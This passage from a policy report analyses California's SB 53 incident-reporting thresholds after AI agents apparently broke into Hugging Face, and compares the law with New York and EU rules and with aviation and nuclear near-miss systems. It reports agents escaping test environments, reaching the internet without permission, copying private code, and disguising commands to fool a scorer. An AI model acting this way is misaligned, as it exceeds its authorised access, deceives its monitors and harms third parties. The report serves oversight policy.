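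According to the September analysis, the changes made to address opposition included limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. Lawmakers therefore appear to have added the harm requirement to get the bill passed, and there is no sign that they added it because they underestimated how bad an AI incident could be.

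### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

California's AI safety law had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The agents copied private code and could read stored secrets. Even if they had taken a frontier model's weights, the theft would have been reportable only if it had led to death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

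**Catastrophic harm.** The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the law's list. But the known damage was far below $1 billion.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt. Under the July 2025 draft, damage to property rights would have been enough to require a report. Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder on its production servers, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack.

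The deception part of the definition requires no injury or damage, and it is the hardest to apply. Agents in some of the transcripts pretended to run one command while running another. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is not a safety control, and that they escaped by exploiting software flaws. The state could reply that a false command also misleads anyone monitoring the agent, and that the test was designed to measure hacking ability rather than dishonesty. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

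Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The gap in the law did little to delay news of the attack itself. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible and announced it the next day, whereas a 15-day deadline would have run until 4 August. The gap mattered more in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If the law had required a report within 15 days, the state would have had one by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the break-in. Officials might not have understood the report's importance, but they could at least have asked questions.

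SB 53 gives the state two other ways to learn about dangers before anyone is hurt. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. Employees who work on these risks can go to the state's attorney general if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. But a company can write a risk assessment without listing its failures, and an employee who comes forward takes a personal risk, even with legal protection.

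### Attempts to change the law

According to Pho, Wiener said Newsom made a mistake by choosing the narrower law. SB 1047 would have required companies to report several kinds of event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, which describes the July attack quite well.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against the year before. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development.

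This proposal would close one important gap, because it covers conduct that *could* cause a breach and applies before a model's release. But the definition closely follows the July attack. An agent that shut down a water utility without reading any confidential files might fall outside it, as might an agent that took over its developer's own systems. A duty to monitor also does not by itself require reporting what the monitoring finds.

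The request may have served OpenAI's interests as well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, cites an expert's view that new rules could hold back competitors less able to afford to comply. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

California has acted several times since then, but apparently without changing the definition of a reportable incident.

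- On 9 September, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for approving independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).
- On 18 September, he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents and describes it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.
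- On 27 October, members of the State Assembly questioned companies and experts about SB 53's results. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reports that they promised a package of bills for the next session.
- On 18 November, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

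SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It doesn't assign any agency to check whether the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" still make sense, so lawmakers will probably have to revise those definitions themselves.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

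California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026).

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a higher harm threshold than California's but a much broader reporting trigger, worded similarly to SB 1047's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's usual 15 days.

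The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, to report serious incidents. It also requires reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

| Rules | Harm threshold | What a company must report | Deadline | Are reports public? |
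|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm to have occurred | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No, but the state must produce anonymised yearly totals |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Harm above the threshold, or certain events that show an increased risk of it | 72 hours | Not required |
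| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One death or serious harm to one person's health; also serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | Any incident that leads to such harm | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Generally not |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable models | Much the same harms | Those harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | Generally not |

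The New York bill combined a high harm threshold with a sensitive reporting trigger. A company would have had to report a model's unrequested behaviour if the behaviour gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of a disaster with 100 casualties, even if nobody had been hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

The EU's threshold for a serious incident is far lower than California's, but authorities still may not hear about near misses, because the AI Act's definition requires an incident to lead to harm. The Code of Practice also covers cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights to another computer. Its five-day deadline might well have applied to the July attack, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the EU's duties apply to models that companies put on the market.

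### Low thresholds and empty records

California's threshold of 50 people is a minimum, so it doesn't show how large a disaster lawmakers had in mind. The precautions don't show this either, because the law lets companies choose them. A developer that prepares for 60 deaths and one that prepares for millions could both comply, provided each publishes a framework and follows it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

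The reporting trigger could still lower severity ceilings later by keeping warning signs out of the evidence that people use to set them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The state decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, so the first report could contain few or no incidents for 2026, even though agents from three major companies hacked real systems that year. A legislator who read only that report might conclude that the danger was small.

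The public databases listed the break-in within weeks. When a law requires reporting only if someone is injured, the official record can be less complete than newspaper coverage.

To see how long this could last, suppose AI agents escape from their test environments ten times in the first year, the number doubles every year, and each escape has a 2% chance of injuring someone.

| After | Total escapes | Chance that a register of injuries is still empty |
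|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 82% |
| 2 years | 30 | 55% |
| 3 years | 70 | 24% |
| 4 years | 150 | 5% |

After three years, the register of injuries has about a one in four chance of being empty, although escapes are happening four times as often as in the first year. A register of escapes would have shown the increase by the end of the second year.

Reports of harmless events also provide the denominator for other calculations. An analyst who knew of 70 escapes without an injury could use the rule of three to put an upper limit of about 4% on the chance that an escape injures someone. Without those reports, the analyst could not tell 70 escapes from none, so they could not calculate a limit and would have no near misses to use in a downward counterfactual search.

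Anonymised totals are even less useful for estimating worst-case harm. If California reports six incidents in a year, an outsider may not be able to tell whether they were independent failures or all came from one fault in a single model. The total would also not show how much worse any of them could have been.

### The case for narrow triggers

SB 53's co-sponsors, quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, described its "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents" as a strength. Two companies could still disagree about whether an event "demonstrably" increased the risk of a catastrophe, because that takes more judgement than recognising a death.

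Companies also worry about the cost of complying with many overlapping rules. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to a California environmental law that it blamed for making housing much harder to build. The complaint has some force if every state sets its own deadlines and definitions, but less when applied to an individual report under SB 53, which needs only the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

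Too many reports could also overwhelm the people who read them. By September 2026, investigators were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a law had required reports on 30,000 episodes and officials had spent an hour on each, the work would have occupied about 17 full-time staff for a year. Lawmakers once planned to send incident reports to the state's justice department, which expected to need eight people for its duties under the bill, at a cost of about $2 million a year.

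A reporting trigger can cover more than injuries without covering every incident. Anthropic's searches of its transcripts found only four serious intrusions into other organisations' systems. A rule requiring companies to report any unauthorised access to an outside system would therefore have produced about four reports from Anthropic, plus OpenAI's reports on Hugging Face and the agents' other victims, few enough for eight people to read carefully.

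Confidentiality is a stronger argument against publishing reports than against collecting them. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker or another company's agent repeat the escape. SB 53 deals with this by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. The state could receive many more reports without publishing any in full, although outside researchers would then depend on whatever summary officials released.

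The 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident. If someone dies, a family, a hospital or the police may reveal what happened. But an agent that escapes a test environment and then returns may leave evidence only in the company's logs. A wider trigger could therefore give companies a reason not to look for incidents, unless it came with a duty to monitor. OpenAI's proposed amendment would help most with this problem, if lawmakers combined it with a duty to report.

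### How other industries treat near misses

Wei and Heim examined nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries to find lessons for AI. They treat whether to collect reports of near misses as a separate design choice from who must report. A system can require reports of events above some threshold and accept voluntary reports of lesser ones. It can also send reports to an agency with no power to punish, which may encourage people to be frank. Wei and Heim discuss when each arrangement is suitable and don't recommend a single design for every purpose.

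When knowledge of a near miss stays inside one company, another company can repeat the mistake. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew did not know about the incident. In 1976, the US government opened a confidential system through which pilots could report mistakes to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Pilots who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

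A voluntary system like this would suit individual engineers at AI companies better than the companies themselves. A pilot who admits an error gains some protection and has little to lose commercially. A company about to release a product has more reason to keep quiet, so the most serious near misses may need a mandatory rule.

Reports must also lead to clear warnings for the people who need them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. The regulator and the manufacturer knew about the event, but nobody gave the operators at Three Mile Island a clear warning. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open there, the operators made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted.

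The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then began to calculate how close each reported event had come to damaging a reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if it left at least a one in a million chance of such damage, even if nothing was harmed. Officials could similarly estimate, for every reported AI escape, how likely the agents were to go on to cause a catastrophe, given what they had already done. They could start with rough probability bands, but they would need reports of escapes in which nobody was hurt.
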